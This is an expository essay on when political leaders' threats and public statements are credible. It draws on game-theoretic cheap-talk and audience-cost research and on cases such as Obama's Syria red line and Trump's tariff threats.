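The same model has another equilibrium, a situation where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. In this one, the company ignores everything the official says. The official then has no reason to choose words truthfully, so the company is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this babbling, though the words may be clear. This can happen even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

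Farrell and Gibbons doubt that babbling would last in a simple case where honesty could work. The speaker could point out that he has no reason to lie, and both sides would gain if the listener believed him. That is plausible for two people who can talk freely, but less so for a president and millions of strangers who have already decided how much to believe his posts.

Both equilibria are possible, so a forecaster has to check the speaker's record to tell which one applies. The president in the earlier invented example was babbling, because the threats were posted 60% of the time whether or not a tariff was coming.

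### One post, several audiences

A leader's post reaches voters, traders and foreign governments at once. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker knows which of two things is true and addresses two audiences, each of which acts on what it believes. The speaker will be honest in public if, whichever thing is true, lying would not bring a larger total gain across the two audiences.

The same calculation applies to three audiences. Suppose a leader may or may not intend to impose a tariff, and can either threaten one or say that none is coming. The invented numbers below show how much he gains or loses by telling each audience the truth instead of a lie, if that audience believes him.

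| Audience | If he means it | If he does not |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign government | +3 | −1 |
| Markets | −2 | +2 |
| His supporters | +2 | −2 |

If only the foreign government were listening, a leader would threaten the tariff whether or not he meant it, because even a bluffing leader would gain 1 from a concession. If only traders were listening, he would always deny planning the tariff, to keep share prices up. In both cases, the audience would learn nothing from what he said. When both are listening, he gains 1 by telling the truth, whether or not he plans the tariff. A leader who means the threat values the concession enough to accept the fall in share prices, but a leader who is bluffing does not. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

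His supporters like tariffs and reward him for threatening one. Once he counts them too, he gains 3 by being honest if he means the threat but loses 1 by being honest if he doesn't, so he will make the threat either way. The other two audiences could have relied on his message if the supporters weren't listening, but now they can't. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and suggest that heads of state who had to negotiate entirely in public might be left with "only vacuous posturing".

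In this example, the threat stays informative as long as the supporters' reward is no more than 1. That reward was probably high when Trump posted about Canadian cars shortly before the midterms. The same words might be better evidence when no election is near, though nobody seems to have tested this on his posts. Even signed orders can have this problem. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster, 2020) includes symbolic executive orders among the inconsequential acts, requiring no sacrifice, that politicians use to show a group that they are on its side.

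Markets can also stop discouraging bluffs, because share prices barely move if traders assume that a leader is bluffing. Reinsch observed that markets had begun to react less to Trump's threats by August. This may mean that the threats had become less informative, not just that traders had got better at reading them.

Sometimes a leader does better by saying nothing. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a government that will build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods and wants residents of both to keep investing in their homes. They may all do so if the government doesn't announce the route, but those in its path will stop if it does.

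These ideas have some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games in a laboratory. Senders conveyed more information when the theory allowed honest communication than when it allowed only babbling, and adding a second audience changed what they conveyed. But the players knew the payoffs, whereas a forecaster has to guess how much a president cares about share prices.

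### Threats that provoke a reaction

Trager's 2010 model shows how a costless threat can be informative. Many scholars of international relations had thought that cheap talk between adversaries was worthless, because every state wants its rivals to think it is willing to fight. But besides giving in or standing firm, the target of a threat can arm itself, find new allies or strike first, and a state that was never willing to fight may not want to risk those responses by making the threat.

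In his main numerical example, the target initially thinks there is a 14% chance that the other state would fight over the issue. It raises that estimate to 31% if the other state makes a threat and lowers it to zero if not. It gives in 66% of the time when threatened and never otherwise. The move from 14% to 31% implies a likelihood ratio of a little under 3. The threat is useful evidence, although more than two-thirds of the states that make it would not carry it out.

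The effect depends on how likely the target is to resist. In a version where the target is more likely to fight, a threat raises the 14% to 49%, because few states would risk making one without meaning it. Where the target is less likely to fight, the figure rises only to 26%. If resistance is almost certain, even determined states stop making threats, because they would rather attack a target that has not prepared, so the absence of a threat is no longer reassuring.

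Trager's main historical case is from 1876, when Russia asked what Germany would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany answered privately, and very delicately, that it could not guarantee its neutrality. The message took no resources to send, but it risked driving Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's main rival. The Russians concluded that Germany would support Austria-Hungary, and a Russian diplomat later said the warning was why Russia abandoned the idea of war.

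A large demand can be informative for a similar reason. In February 1991, Iraq offered to leave Kuwait within 21 days, but the United States insisted on seven, which was too little time for the Iraqi army to take its equipment. Trager (2013) argues in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* that this made sense only if the faster timetable mattered a great deal to the Americans, since they were giving up a withdrawal they could probably have had. Trump's demand for Greenland was even larger, but it was weaker evidence because he could still settle for less, which he did.

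To find out whether officials learn from such statements, Trager (2017), in *How Perceptions of Intentions Form*, recorded the conclusions that British officials drew between 1855 and July 1914 about the security plans of Austria-Hungary, France, Germany and Russia. He used the Confidential Print, documents that the British Foreign Office circulated to ministers and the monarch. His appendix, *The Inference Dataset* (2017), explains that he counted each distinct pairing of a cause with a conclusion as one inference, however often it was repeated. About half of the inferences came from diplomatic encounters, a much larger share than came from military factors such as weapons building, according to Anne Sartori, a political scientist who reviewed the book in Maddux, Hall and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-16* (2020). She also reports that threats from weaker adversaries conveyed more, as Trager's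 theory predicts, because those adversaries risked more by making them.

These data show that officials changed their minds after hearing statements, but not whether they were right to. Sartori also points out that Foreign Office staff may have written more about diplomacy because it was their job, and that they may not have known or admitted their real reasons. Todd Hall, another reviewer, doubts that the findings would hold outside a small group of experienced diplomats who shared the same conventions. The findings may therefore not apply to posts that millions of people can read.

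Trager's reasoning still suggests that a tariff threat is better evidence of future policy when the target can retaliate or take its trade elsewhere, because an empty threat is then riskier. A threat against the European Union should therefore be better evidence than the same threat against a small country with few other customers. Brian Rathbun, a third reviewer, objects that a purely rational target would not damage useful cooperation just because someone had threatened it. Trager replies that a target may look for protection elsewhere without being outraged.

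### Why a candidate might admit to an unpopular view

Election campaigns present the same puzzle, because every candidate has a reason to claim to agree with the voters. Kartik and Van Weelden (2017), in *Informative Cheap Talk in Elections*, explain why some candidates might not. In their model, a politician's preferences may or may not match the typical voter's. After the election, the winner learns facts that voters don't know and then chooses a policy. Because the winner wants to be seen as sharing the voters' preferences, he or she may pander by choosing whatever looks popular, even when the facts favour another policy.

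A politician whose views are uncertain has the most to gain from pandering. One who has openly disagreed with the voters has no reputation for sharing their views to protect, and will respond to the facts, though with a bias. If pandering is bad enough, voters are better off with the politician who openly disagrees with them. As Kartik and Van Weelden put it, "a known devil may be better than an unknown angel". They suggest that Richard Nixon, a known anti-communist, may have served voters better on relations with China than a moderate who was afraid of looking soft.

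In the informative equilibrium, candidates who agree with the voters always say so, while those who disagree sometimes admit it and sometimes lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of candidates agree with the voters and that 40% of the others admit they don't. Out of 100 candidates, 80 then claim to agree and 50 of them mean it, so the claim raises the chance that a candidate agrees from 50% to only 62.5%. A candidate who admits to disagreeing certainly does, because those who agree always say so. Forecasters should therefore give more weight to a promise that a candidate's own voters dislike than to a popular one.

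In an earlier draft by Kartik and Van Weelden (2014), this works only if candidates care much more about their reputation than about policy, and care a great deal about winning. The evidence for the model is mostly anecdotal, such as John McCain naming his campaign bus the "Straight Talk Express". Other explanations are simpler. Some candidates may just be honest, and some may want to win only if the public supports what they plan to do.

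### When the assumptions fail

These models mostly assume one speaker who knows the relevant facts, has a bias that listeners understand, and chooses words for their effect. Governments often break all of these assumptions.

Hearing from several officials can help the listener, even when they seem to contradict each other. Suppose that one official exaggerates the risk of a tariff by 5 points and calls it "likely", while another understates it by 5 points and calls it "unlikely". The first would say "likely" at anything above 47%, and the second would say "unlikely" at anything below 53%, so the probability must be between 47% and 53%. This assumes that each speaks as if the other were silent. The listener learns much less if the officials coordinate, or if neither knows what will happen, as with the Reserve Bank of Australia's 2024 date.

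Uncertainty about a speaker's bias weakens some words more than others. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the official has a bias of 5 points and a 50% chance that the official always says "likely". If the first kind of official keeps to the same three ranges, the company should expect a 58% chance of a tariff when it hears "likely", down from 73% when it knew the bias was 5 points. When it hears "unlikely", it should still expect about a 7% chance, because only the first kind of official says that.

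Speakers may also be less calculating than the models assume. Some dislike lying or want to protect a reputation for honesty, which makes their words more informative than the models predict. Others post when they are angry, and estimating their incentives won't explain what they wrote.

Finally, officials rarely rely on words alone. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, points out that people usually communicate in several ways at once, and that lying has a downside for the speaker in some of them. A president who threatens a tariff may also open an investigation, which takes staff time and creates a legal record. If the law requires an investigation and he doesn't open one, the threat is probably less credible than its wording suggests.

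## Threats that are costly to abandon

Some public statements are at least a little hard for the speaker to abandon. A president who has told the country on television that he will defend an ally can't drop the idea as easily as a passing remark, and because he knows this, he may not say it unless he means it. The political scientist James Fearon used the term "audience cost" for the penalty a leader faces at home for making a public threat and then backing down. This penalty adds to whatever the leader loses by giving way on the issue itself.

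*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) treats a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders. At each moment, either leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. The other side can therefore learn something about a leader's resolve, or willingness to accept the losses from acting rather than give way, when that leader keeps escalating.

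### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders can tie their hands by making it damaging to back down later, for example by issuing a public ultimatum. They can also sink costs by spending money in advance that they cannot recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops.

An invented example shows the effect of tying hands. Stopping a foreign government's policy is worth 20 units to a leader. Acting against it would cost the leader between 0 and 100 units, with every value equally likely, and only the leader knows the figure. If the government refuses to stop, the leader acts when the cost is below 20, which is 20% of the time. If backing down after a public threat costs another 30 units, for a total of 50, a leader who has made the threat acts whenever acting costs less than 50.

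The penalty also changes who makes threats, so the share of threats that are sincere can be above half. Suppose the target gives in to half of all threats. With no penalty, a threat carries no risk and may work, so all 100 leaders make one, but only 20 mean it. With a penalty of 30, a leader who plans to back down if defied has a 50% chance of losing 50. The average loss is 25, compared with 20 for saying nothing, so leaders who are bluffing make no threat. A leader who would lose 45 by acting also stays quiet, because making the threat would mean an average loss of 22.5. Only leaders who would lose less than 40 by acting make threats, and all of them would follow through.

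| Penalty for backing down | Leaders who threaten, out of 100 | Leaders who threaten and would act if defied |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 30 |
| 30 | 40 | 40 |

A penalty of 10 makes a few more leaders carry out their threats but discourages no bluffs. In this example, bluffing stops only when the penalty passes 20. With a penalty of 30, half of the 40 leaders who threaten would have let the matter drop if they had said nothing, so the threat changes policy as well as revealing it. Leaders still act on only 20 of the 40 threats, because the other 20 targets give in. If targets came to believe these threats and gave in more than 60% of the time, bluffing would become worthwhile again.

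A government can instead sink costs, for example by moving troops to a border. Suppose the move costs 15 and raises the chance that the target gives in by 50 percentage points. A government that would gain 50 from the concession would find the move worthwhile, but one that would gain 20 would not, so anyone who sees the troops move learns that the government cares a good deal about the issue. But the money is gone whether or not the government fights, so spending it creates no new reason to fight if the target holds out.

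Many measures both sink costs and tie a leader's hands. Military moves do so, according to Slantchev, a political scientist who has modelled military coercion. Troops at a border cost money from the day they arrive, and a leader who brings them home with nothing to show for it looks foolish.

Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two types. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the leader does, like the rent on a foreign base. Leaders pay reducible costs at the start but recover some of them by following through. For example, a government that sets up a system for collecting a new tariff gets its money back only if it collects the tariff. In Quek's experiments, all four types could make a threat more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when low.

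A president who only posts a threat commits almost no resources. Whether the post makes it harder for him to back down depends on four conditions: the public notices the threat, it punishes a retreat, the president expects that punishment, and the adversary sees this. The fourth affects whether the threat will work, but a forecaster who only wants to know whether the president would act if defied needs only the first three.

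### The public notices

Voters can punish a leader for backing down only if they hear about it. Potter and Baum (2010) argue in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication* that the theory therefore depends on a free press, because without one people have no reliable way to learn that their leader's foreign policy has failed.

Voters must also be able to tell that the leader has broken his word. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) points out that if a leader warns only of unspecified consequences at an unspecified time, nobody can show that he failed to deliver them. Trump's tariff threats usually pass this test, since they often name a rate and a date, but there may be too many for voters to track. Bloomberg's analysts counted 49 threats and investigations in about 15 months, and few voters could say what happened to the threatened tariff over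 wildfire smoke. A threat that dominates the news for weeks is probably harder to drop than one of several made in the same month, though none of the experiments cited here tested this directly.

### The public punishes a retreat

The best-known test is a survey experiment that Michael Tomz published in 2007. He asked Americans to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president had stayed out from the beginning, while others read that he had threatened to push the invaders out and then done nothing. The invaders won in both versions, but the share of people who disapproved of the president was about 16 percentage points higher when he had made the empty threat.

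In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) tested whether partisan voters excuse their own president for backing down. They ran the test during the transition after the 2016 election, naming the leader in the story as Trump, Barack Obama or just "The President". Republicans punished Trump for backing down as much as Democrats did. But both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that the retreat was "in America's interest", and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this from him.

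Almost any leader can offer that excuse, so experiments that leave it out probably overstate the penalty. Evers and colleagues also ran their study before Trump took office, so their respondents had not yet watched him drop dozens of threats. Voters who have seen this may now expect threats to be dropped.

Respondents may also be punishing leaders for incompetence rather than for breaking a threat. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Nomikos 2019) describes experiments by Nomikos and Nicholas Sambanis that separated inconsistency from incompetence, meaning a failure to get the result that people wanted or expected. Perceived incompetence accounted for a 28% drop in approval, much more than inconsistency did.

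Nomikos thinks the usual experiment confuses disapproval of breaking a threat with disapproval of poor judgment because it gives respondents so little information. Someone who reads that a president made a threat and backed down may guess that he misjudged the enemy, while someone who reads that he stayed out from the start may assume he had a good reason. When Nomikos and Sambanis told respondents that military advisers expected an intervention to succeed, approval for staying out fell and the extra penalty for backing down shrank.

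In another test, Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down. They should not have cared if people punish a retreat because it damages their own country's reputation. People may instead dislike politicians who say one thing and do another. A leader could still lose votes for that, but the reason would have little to do with national honour.

Snyder and Borghard studied crises since 1945, including the Suez crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found very little evidence of audience costs. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat to use it. The few leaders who suffered politically faced voters who already wanted a hard line and had often pressed for the threat. Those leaders would probably have been in trouble for doing nothing even if they had made no threat.

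A poll on the policy may therefore be more useful to a forecaster than the wording of the threat. If voters want the policy, a leader has a reason to carry it out even without having promised to, and if they don't want it, they are likely to forgive a retreat. But unpopular threats can still be sincere. Nomikos cited a poll in which only 12% of Americans supported a pre-emptive attack on Iran and concluded that voters would not punish Trump for failing to carry out threats against Iran. The United States still went to war with Iran in 2026.

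### The leader expects punishment

A penalty for backing down holds a leader to a threat only if backing down would be worse for the leader than carrying it out. Trager and Vavreck (2011) observe in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the two. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down might lose more by fighting a war. Trager and Vavreck therefore ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

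Leaders may also avoid exposing themselves to the penalty. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no threat that committed a leader who was not already committed. Leaders spoke of "grave consequences" far more often than they named a military response. If they needed a way out, they could say that the threat didn't cover what the opponent had done, that a concession elsewhere had settled the matter, or that a token gesture had already fulfilled the threat.

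The same study gives forecasters a reason to take clear ultimatums seriously. Leaders who issued them had almost always decided to fight already, and some wanted the diplomacy to justify an attack. A clear threat was therefore strong evidence that a leader would fight, even though making it may not have committed the leader to do so. This inference depends on the speaker usually being vague, as diplomats in those crises were. Trump names exact rates even for tariffs he never imposes, such as the 200% tariff on European wine, so precision is weaker evidence from him.

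Reiter (2025) takes the objection furthest, in the *Introduction* to a book on tied hands. Fearon had written that leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs. Reiter argues that they do the opposite, because a leader with tied hands could be dragged into "the wrong war", which would be disastrous. Even alliance treaties, which look like firm commitments to fight, have since 1945 always included wording that lets a member stay out. In Reiter's account, leaders avoid tying their hands partly because it might work and leave them unable to back out.

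Branislav Slantchev's *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012) makes a similar point in reply to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, whose 2012 study of great-power crises found little evidence of audience costs. Trachtenberg claims both that democratic leaders avoid public commitments because they don't want public opinion to constrain them and that adversaries ignore such commitments. Slantchev sees a tension between these claims, because leaders would have no reason to avoid commitments that didn't bind them, and if commitments do bind, adversaries would have to be remarkably slow not to notice.

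The reply is good, but it doesn't settle the matter. Leaders have other reasons to avoid public threats, as Slantchev accepts. A threat can provoke the opponent, bring in other countries or make it more humiliating for the target to give way. Leaders may also overestimate how much voters will care, in which case audience costs would affect their decisions even if voters turned out to be forgiving.

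Some of Trachtenberg's own cases show leaders who failed to keep their options open. During the 1898 confrontation with France over Fashoda, in Sudan, the British prime minister, Lord Salisbury, went public to show an angry British public that he was not giving anything away. After that he could not make even minor concessions. In 1911 the German foreign minister, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling in a dispute with France over Morocco, which made backing down politically damaging. Germany backed down anyway, and its government suffered badly for it.

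### The adversary sees the cost

An audience cost can't persuade an adversary who doesn't know about it. The course notes *Audience costs* quote Trachtenberg's version of this requirement, which is that the adversary must understand that democratic leaders "would find it hard to give way". He found little evidence that adversaries reasoned this way.

*Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* (Takei, Moon and Imada, 2026) describes a survey of 1,404 Americans conducted in October 2025. Respondents read about a dispute between the United States and an unnamed Country A over an American military base next to Country A. In one version, Country A threatened to remove the base by force, then did nothing when the US said the base would stay. In the other, Country A never made a threat. Respondents then guessed whether the people of Country A approved of how their leader had handled the situation.

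The share of respondents who thought that Country A's people approved was 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat. The drop was similar whether the story described Country A as a democracy (27.1 points) or a dictatorship (30.0 points), and the difference was well within what chance could produce.

Before learning how the dispute ended, respondents had also judged how likely an attack was. A threat raised the share who thought an attack likely by 21.8 percentage points if it came from a democracy and 23.7 if it came from a dictatorship. Respondents clearly took the threat as evidence, but not necessarily because they were thinking about the leader's approval at home. In the cheap-talk models, a threat can be informative even when there is no penalty for dropping it.

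Takei and colleagues found no sign that people on the receiving end of a threat find it more credible when it comes from a democracy. In theory they should, because voters can remove a leader who backs down. But Takei and colleagues cite research by Jessica Weeks, which suggests that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as high as those of democracies. In these autocracies, generals or party officials, rather than voters, may punish the leader.

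Their respondents were members of the public, and officials who have to judge a real threat may reason differently. The respondents may also have been projecting their own views. Nomikos and Sambanis found that Americans disapprove of foreign leaders who back down, so Americans might naturally assume that those leaders' own citizens do too.

The historical evidence is mixed. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian leaders did not understand American audience costs as the theory requires, and Trachtenberg doubts that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gave much weight to American domestic politics during the Cuban missile crisis. Slantchev replies that Trachtenberg's own material shows the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, worrying about American domestic politics. During a crisis in 1878, Russia's ambassador in London advised his government not to let warlike British talk provoke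 it. Slantchev notes that the ambassador could give this advice and still believe that public opinion would make it hard for Britain to compromise. Russia gave way at the Congress of Berlin, and the blame ruined the ambassador's career.

Adversaries may also ignore the sunk costs a government pays to make its threats credible. Takei and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Quek in which more determined players were more likely to pay costs in advance, but players who saw them do so did not find their threats more credible.

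### Why real crises show so few penalties

If democratic leaders face higher audience costs, their threats should work more often. Early statistical studies seemed to show this. In 2012 Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found that many of the disputes in the standard data had not involved a coercive threat. When they used data on actual military threats, they found that democracies were no more successful than other governments.

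Defenders of the theory reply that the strongest audience costs go unobserved. In the invented example, a penalty of 30 stopped all bluffing, so a historian of that world would never find a leader who suffered it. With a penalty of 10, all 100 leaders would make threats, 50 targets would defy them and 35 leaders would back down. The historian would see those 35 suffer a small penalty and might conclude that audience costs are always small.

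This is another selection effect. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, report that some researchers call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science for this reason. The argument is sound, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because supporters can explain both cases in which leaders pay a penalty and the absence of such cases.

Selection can also make it look as if audience costs exist where there are none. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) point out in *Territorial Issues, Audience Costs, and the Democratic Peace* that democracies rarely have territorial disputes, the kind most likely to lead to war. Their leaders can therefore be more selective about which crises to bargain over. If democratic threats succeed more often in some dataset, it may be because democracies pick easier cases.

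Experiments avoid the problem because the researcher decides at random which leader makes a threat, but the crises are imaginary. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco instead fitted a model of repeated crises to real disputes and estimated how large each country's audience costs would have to be to explain its behaviour. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the accuracy of the model. The model includes what countries expect to happen next. For example, a country may back down despite a large audience cost, but only if it expects the peace that follows to last. A retreat therefore doesn't show that the cost was small.

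Overall, the evidence suggests that people dislike empty threats, but usually not enough to make a leader do something costly that voters don't want. Their dislike is more likely to determine whether a leader acts when the leader was already close to acting.

### The red line in Syria

On 20 August 2012, Obama told reporters that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross "a red line" and "would change my calculus". On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States blamed the Syrian government. On 31 August, Obama announced that he had decided on military strikes but would first ask Congress to approve them. Congress looked likely to refuse. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Russia and the United States agreed on terms on 14 September, and Obama never ordered the strikes.

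Audience costs clearly seem not to have held Obama to his threat against Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. The threat was famous, but it did not deter Assad, and Obama publicly backed away from it. Polls at the time showed that more Americans opposed strikes than supported them. Obama faced fierce criticism in Washington for hesitating, but a large part of the electorate got the policy it preferred. This fits Snyder and Borghard's view that voters judge the policy more than the leader's consistency.

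The original remark also left Obama other options, since saying that his calculus would change did not commit him to military action. In early September he went further and told reporters, "I didn't set a red line. The world set a red line." He was arguing for strikes at the time, but the statement made the commitment less personally his.

Still, the red line probably affected Obama's decisions. He had avoided direct military intervention against Assad for two years, but he came close to ordering it after Ghouta. In terms of the invented example, the remark may have raised the highest cost at which he was willing to act from 20 to 30 or 40, while opposition in Congress and the British parliament's vote against taking part pushed the cost of acting above that. It is hard to be sure, because a chemical attack on that scale would have put any president under pressure to respond.

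Obama's threat failed to prevent the attack, but the prospect of strikes then helped persuade Syria to hand over its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which he had not originally demanded. The concession was real but incomplete. In 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and Trump responded with cruise missiles.

The United States did not strike Syria by the end of September 2013. A forecast of 50% on 31 August may still have been reasonable, since President Obama had just said that he had decided to act. But a forecaster who assumed that he could not back down after such a famous statement would have been overconfident. Obama had also asked Congress for a vote he might well lose, which was better evidence of what would happen.

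### The ability to follow through

Obama had the military means to act but lacked the votes. McManus argues in *Statements of resolve* that scholars have paid too little attention to this kind of gap between military and political ability. McManus coded American presidents' statements that the country was committed to a position and would not back down, and studied three Cold War conflicts in detail. Adversaries considered domestic politics as well as military strength, so such statements could make them give way only when the president had enough physical and political ability to follow through.

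A president who says "we will not back down" has made it harder to retreat, but that matters little if Congress or the courts can stop him from going forward. Legal authority matters for tariff threats in much the same way that military capability matters for military ones, so equally firm tariff threats made before and after the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling should lead to different forecasts.

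McManus measured whether adversaries gave way, while Prorok and Cil (2022), in *Cheap talk or costly commitment?*, studied whether speakers kept their promises. They collected public statements by government and rebel leaders in civil wars and compared them with how far each side carried out its peace agreements between 1989 and 2014. Sides whose leaders had publicly committed to peace were significantly more likely to make progress. This held even when provisions were difficult, when other groups threatened to wreck the agreement, or when the other side was not doing its part.

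Their opening example is Jonas Savimbi, who led the UNITA rebels in Angola. UNITA signed a peace agreement in 1994, and in early 1995 the American envoy, Paul Hare, repeatedly urged Savimbi to endorse it in public. By the end of March, UNITA had issued an official statement of support and given peacekeepers better access to its territory. Those steps seem a bigger sacrifice than a few words from Savimbi, but Hare kept asking him to endorse the agreement publicly.

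Prorok and Cil think public statements constrain leaders because followers will punish a leader who goes back on them. The obvious alternative explanation is that leaders who already intend to make peace are more willing to say so. Prorok and Cil tried to control for this statistically, but such adjustments are rarely conclusive.

A public statement may predict policy because it binds the leader or because it reveals what the leader already wanted. A forecaster can use it as evidence in either case, but the difference matters to a mediator. If statements bind, it is worth pressing a reluctant leader to make one. If they only reveal existing intentions, a statement made under pressure will change nothing and will be weaker evidence than a voluntary one.

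### What makes a statement costly to drop

A statement is harder to abandon if the speaker commits to an exact action and deadline, and if many people are watching. But research on audiences suggests that these factors matter less than whether the people who could punish the speaker want the policy. A leader who has promised supporters something they care about, and who can deliver it without anyone else's approval, would find it much harder to back down than one who has made a dramatic threat that most voters would be relieved to see dropped.

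A threat is easier to abandon when the government has a ready excuse. A government that demands "a better deal" can count almost any agreement as better, while one that demands an immediate and complete concession has fewer excuses for accepting less. A threat is also harder to abandon once the government has spent money on it or given businesses a reason to rely on it. For instance, companies that build factories because they expect a promised tariff to protect them will lobby the government to impose it.

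Trump's 24 August post about Canadian cars has some of these features. It gives an exact rate and date, so anyone can check on 1 January whether he kept his word. Because it sets no condition, he also can't back down simply by saying that Canada has met one.

Trump could still drop the threat easily because he has no signed order to revoke. The voters most likely to mind are those who support tariffs on Canada, and the midterm elections are over. If he and Carney announce even an interim deal in Miami, he can say the threat worked, and few of his supporters are likely to complain that he never raised the tariff.

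## What an unfulfilled threat says about the next one

If Trump drops the tariff on Canadian cars, the Canadian government will have another unfulfilled threat to consider the next time he makes one. It might conclude that he often says things he doesn't mean, which would hurt his reputation for honesty, or that he gives way once a policy becomes painful, which would hurt his reputation for resolve.

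These conclusions lead to different forecasts. If only his honesty is in doubt, forecasters should give his posts less weight but trust a signed order as much as before. If his resolve is in doubt, they should also expect him to withdraw some signed orders and back down in disputes where he made no threat.

Nobody forced Trump to drop his threatened 100% tariff on foreign films, so forecasters can learn little about his resolve from that decision. But he backed down from his threat of 100% tariffs on China after China used its control of rare-earth minerals and stopped buying American soybeans, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump keeps making threats. Washington and the world have stopped flinching* (August 2026). That retreat is evidence of how much pressure he will take.

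### Why leaders might protect an honest record

Anne Sartori's *The Might of the Pen* (2003) treats diplomacy as cheap talk between states that will face each other in many later disputes. A state caught bluffing has more trouble communicating and getting what it wants in the near future. States can therefore have a reason to be honest even when a particular lie would carry no direct penalty.

The value of an honest record depends on how long a leader expects to use it. In a hypothetical example, a bluff has a 50% chance of winning 10 units. If it fails, nobody believes the leader for five years, and being believed is worth 3 units a year. On average, the bluff gains 5 units and loses 7.5, so it isn't worth making. A leader with two years left in office would lose only 3 units on average, so the same bluff would be worth making.

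Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, compare what happens when the record of past threats belongs to the country and when it belongs to the leader. If it belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove one who is caught bluffing, presumably because a successor could start with a clean record. Diplomacy should then work better when voters can punish their leaders. Trump is in his last term, so the prospect of punishment by voters probably restrains him less than it did most of the presidents scholars have studied.

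In Guisinger and Smith's model, others believe a statement only if the speaker has a clean record. Real governments are less strict. Canadian officials, for example, have watched Trump drop many threats and still prepare for the next one, so they seem to discount what he says without ignoring it.

### Whether past retreats matter at all

Daryl Press, a political scientist, argues that governments barely consider an adversary's record when they judge its threats. They ask whether the adversary has the power to carry out the threat and enough at stake to want to. Marquez (2014), in *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"*, quotes him as saying that threats that meet both conditions will be believed "even if the country has bluffed in the past".

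Press's best evidence comes from the crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962, when the Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down. In *What causes credibility?* (2001), Press found from American and British archives that officials took Soviet threats more seriously as the period went on. They did not judge the Soviets by their reputation, although they worried constantly about the reputations of their own countries. *The Credibility of Power* (Press, 2004) reports a similar pattern in the 1930s, when German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them once it favoured Germany.

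Press studied what officials believed, not what they should have believed. An official who ignores a long record of bluffs may be making a mistake. Treating interests and past behaviour as rival explanations is also a problem, because governments learn about each other's interests partly from past behaviour.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo make this objection in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), using the example of the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina invaded in 1982. The Argentine foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had concluded that Britain would negotiate rather than fight, based on its behaviour since the Suez crisis of 1956, and most recently in Rhodesia. Once the crisis began, Argentine officials said only that Britain did not care enough about the islands. A historian who read only the records of the crisis would therefore see a judgement about Britain's interests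 and miss the past behaviour behind it. Britain did have a reputation for negotiating, but the prediction based on it was wrong, because Britain fought.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested their argument on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force, and assumed that the effect faded by a tenth each year. A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. The comparison controls for military strength, distance, alliances and how many disputes the country had been in.

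Yielding also made challenges from other countries more likely, but the effect was weaker. Excluding the country that had won the concession, the chance of a challenge rose by about 60%. The effect also depended on the issue. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than fifteen times as likely, but yielding over something else had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. By this logic, Trump's retreat over film tariffs should barely affect how anyone interprets his threats of war.

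The study measures how often others challenge a country, not how often that country carries out its next threat. Countries that back down may also have weaknesses that aren't in the data, although the result held when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself over time. Backing down had a smaller effect than many of the measures of power and circumstance in the same analysis, so Press is at least right that power matters more.

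### First impressions of a leader

Danielle Lupton, a political scientist, argues that reputations attach to individual leaders and form early. In experiments reported in *Leaders, Perceptions, and Reputations for Resolve* (2014), she found that people's first judgements of a leader strongly affected their later ones. Her 2020 book adds a study of how Khrushchev saw Dwight Eisenhower and John F. Kennedy, which several scholars discuss in Debs, Blankenship and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 14-12* (2023). Eisenhower quickly earned a reputation for resolve. Kennedy had campaigned on tough talk but wavered during the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April 1961, and Khrushchev changed his mind about Kennedy only after Kennedy had responded firmly several times.

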